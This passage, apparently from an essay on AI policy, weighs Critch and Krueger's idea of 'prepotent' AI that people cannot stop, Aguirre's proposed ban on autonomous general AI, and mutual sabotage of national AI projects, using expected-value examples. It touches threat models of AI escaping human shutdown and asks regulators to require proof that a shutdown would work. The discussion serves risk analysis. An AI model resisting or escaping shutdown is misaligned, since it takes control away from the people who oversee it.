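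In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that if countries sabotaged each other's AI projects, the attacks would continue until the countries could no longer race or no longer attack each other, which would probably mean a catastrophic war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the situation to the nuclear stalemate and think it could be stable if each country knew how the others would respond. However, sabotage of a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, can look like an ordinary bug. That makes secret sabotage less likely to start a war, but it also makes it harder for a country to know whether a rival has crossed an agreed line.

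The two proposals could support each other. A ban on autonomous general AI would need some way to deal with countries that broke it, and a threat of sabotage would be less dangerous if countries had agreed in advance which projects to ban.

### The case against relying on the distinction

People may not know that a technology has become prepotent until they try to stop it and fail. As a result, a company could defend almost any release by saying that its system was not prepotent, and a regulator would find it hard to prove otherwise.

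Small errors also add up. If experts are right 95% of the time when they call a technology stoppable, and people stop a stoppable technology in time 95% of the time, there is only about a 90% chance that people will limit the damage. In the earlier example, that is below the 93% needed to break even, and the expected value is about −0.26.

This objection is strong against permitting everything on one side of the line, but less so against using the distinction at all, because uncertainty about whether people could stop a technology is itself a reason for caution. Before allowing wide use, a regulator could require developers to show that a shutdown would work, with a large margin for error. This rule would sometimes delay a harmless technology, and those delays should count against it.

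Focusing on extinction can also draw attention away from grave harms that people could survive and eventually stop. Suppose 50 non-prepotent technologies each have a 10% chance of causing a loss of 2. Their combined expected loss is 10, the same as for one technology with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. A regulator who looked only for prepotence would ignore all 50. The harms Aguirre lists in Keep The Future Human include unemployment, mass surveillance and the end of democracy in some countries, none of which requires prepotent AI.

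Even calling such harms "reversible" can mislead, because a country may recover from a famine or a dictatorship, but the deaths are permanent. Critch and Krueger say they leave out other harms to keep their subject manageable, and that this is not a judgement of how much those harms matter. A reader who uses their definition to set public priorities could easily forget this.

Work on harms that people would survive can also help prevent extinction. Critch and Krueger expect some methods for making present AI safe and fair to later help prevent extinction, if they still work with more powerful systems. Harms that people survive, such as a war, can also make prepotence more likely by leaving the survivors less able to shut AI down.
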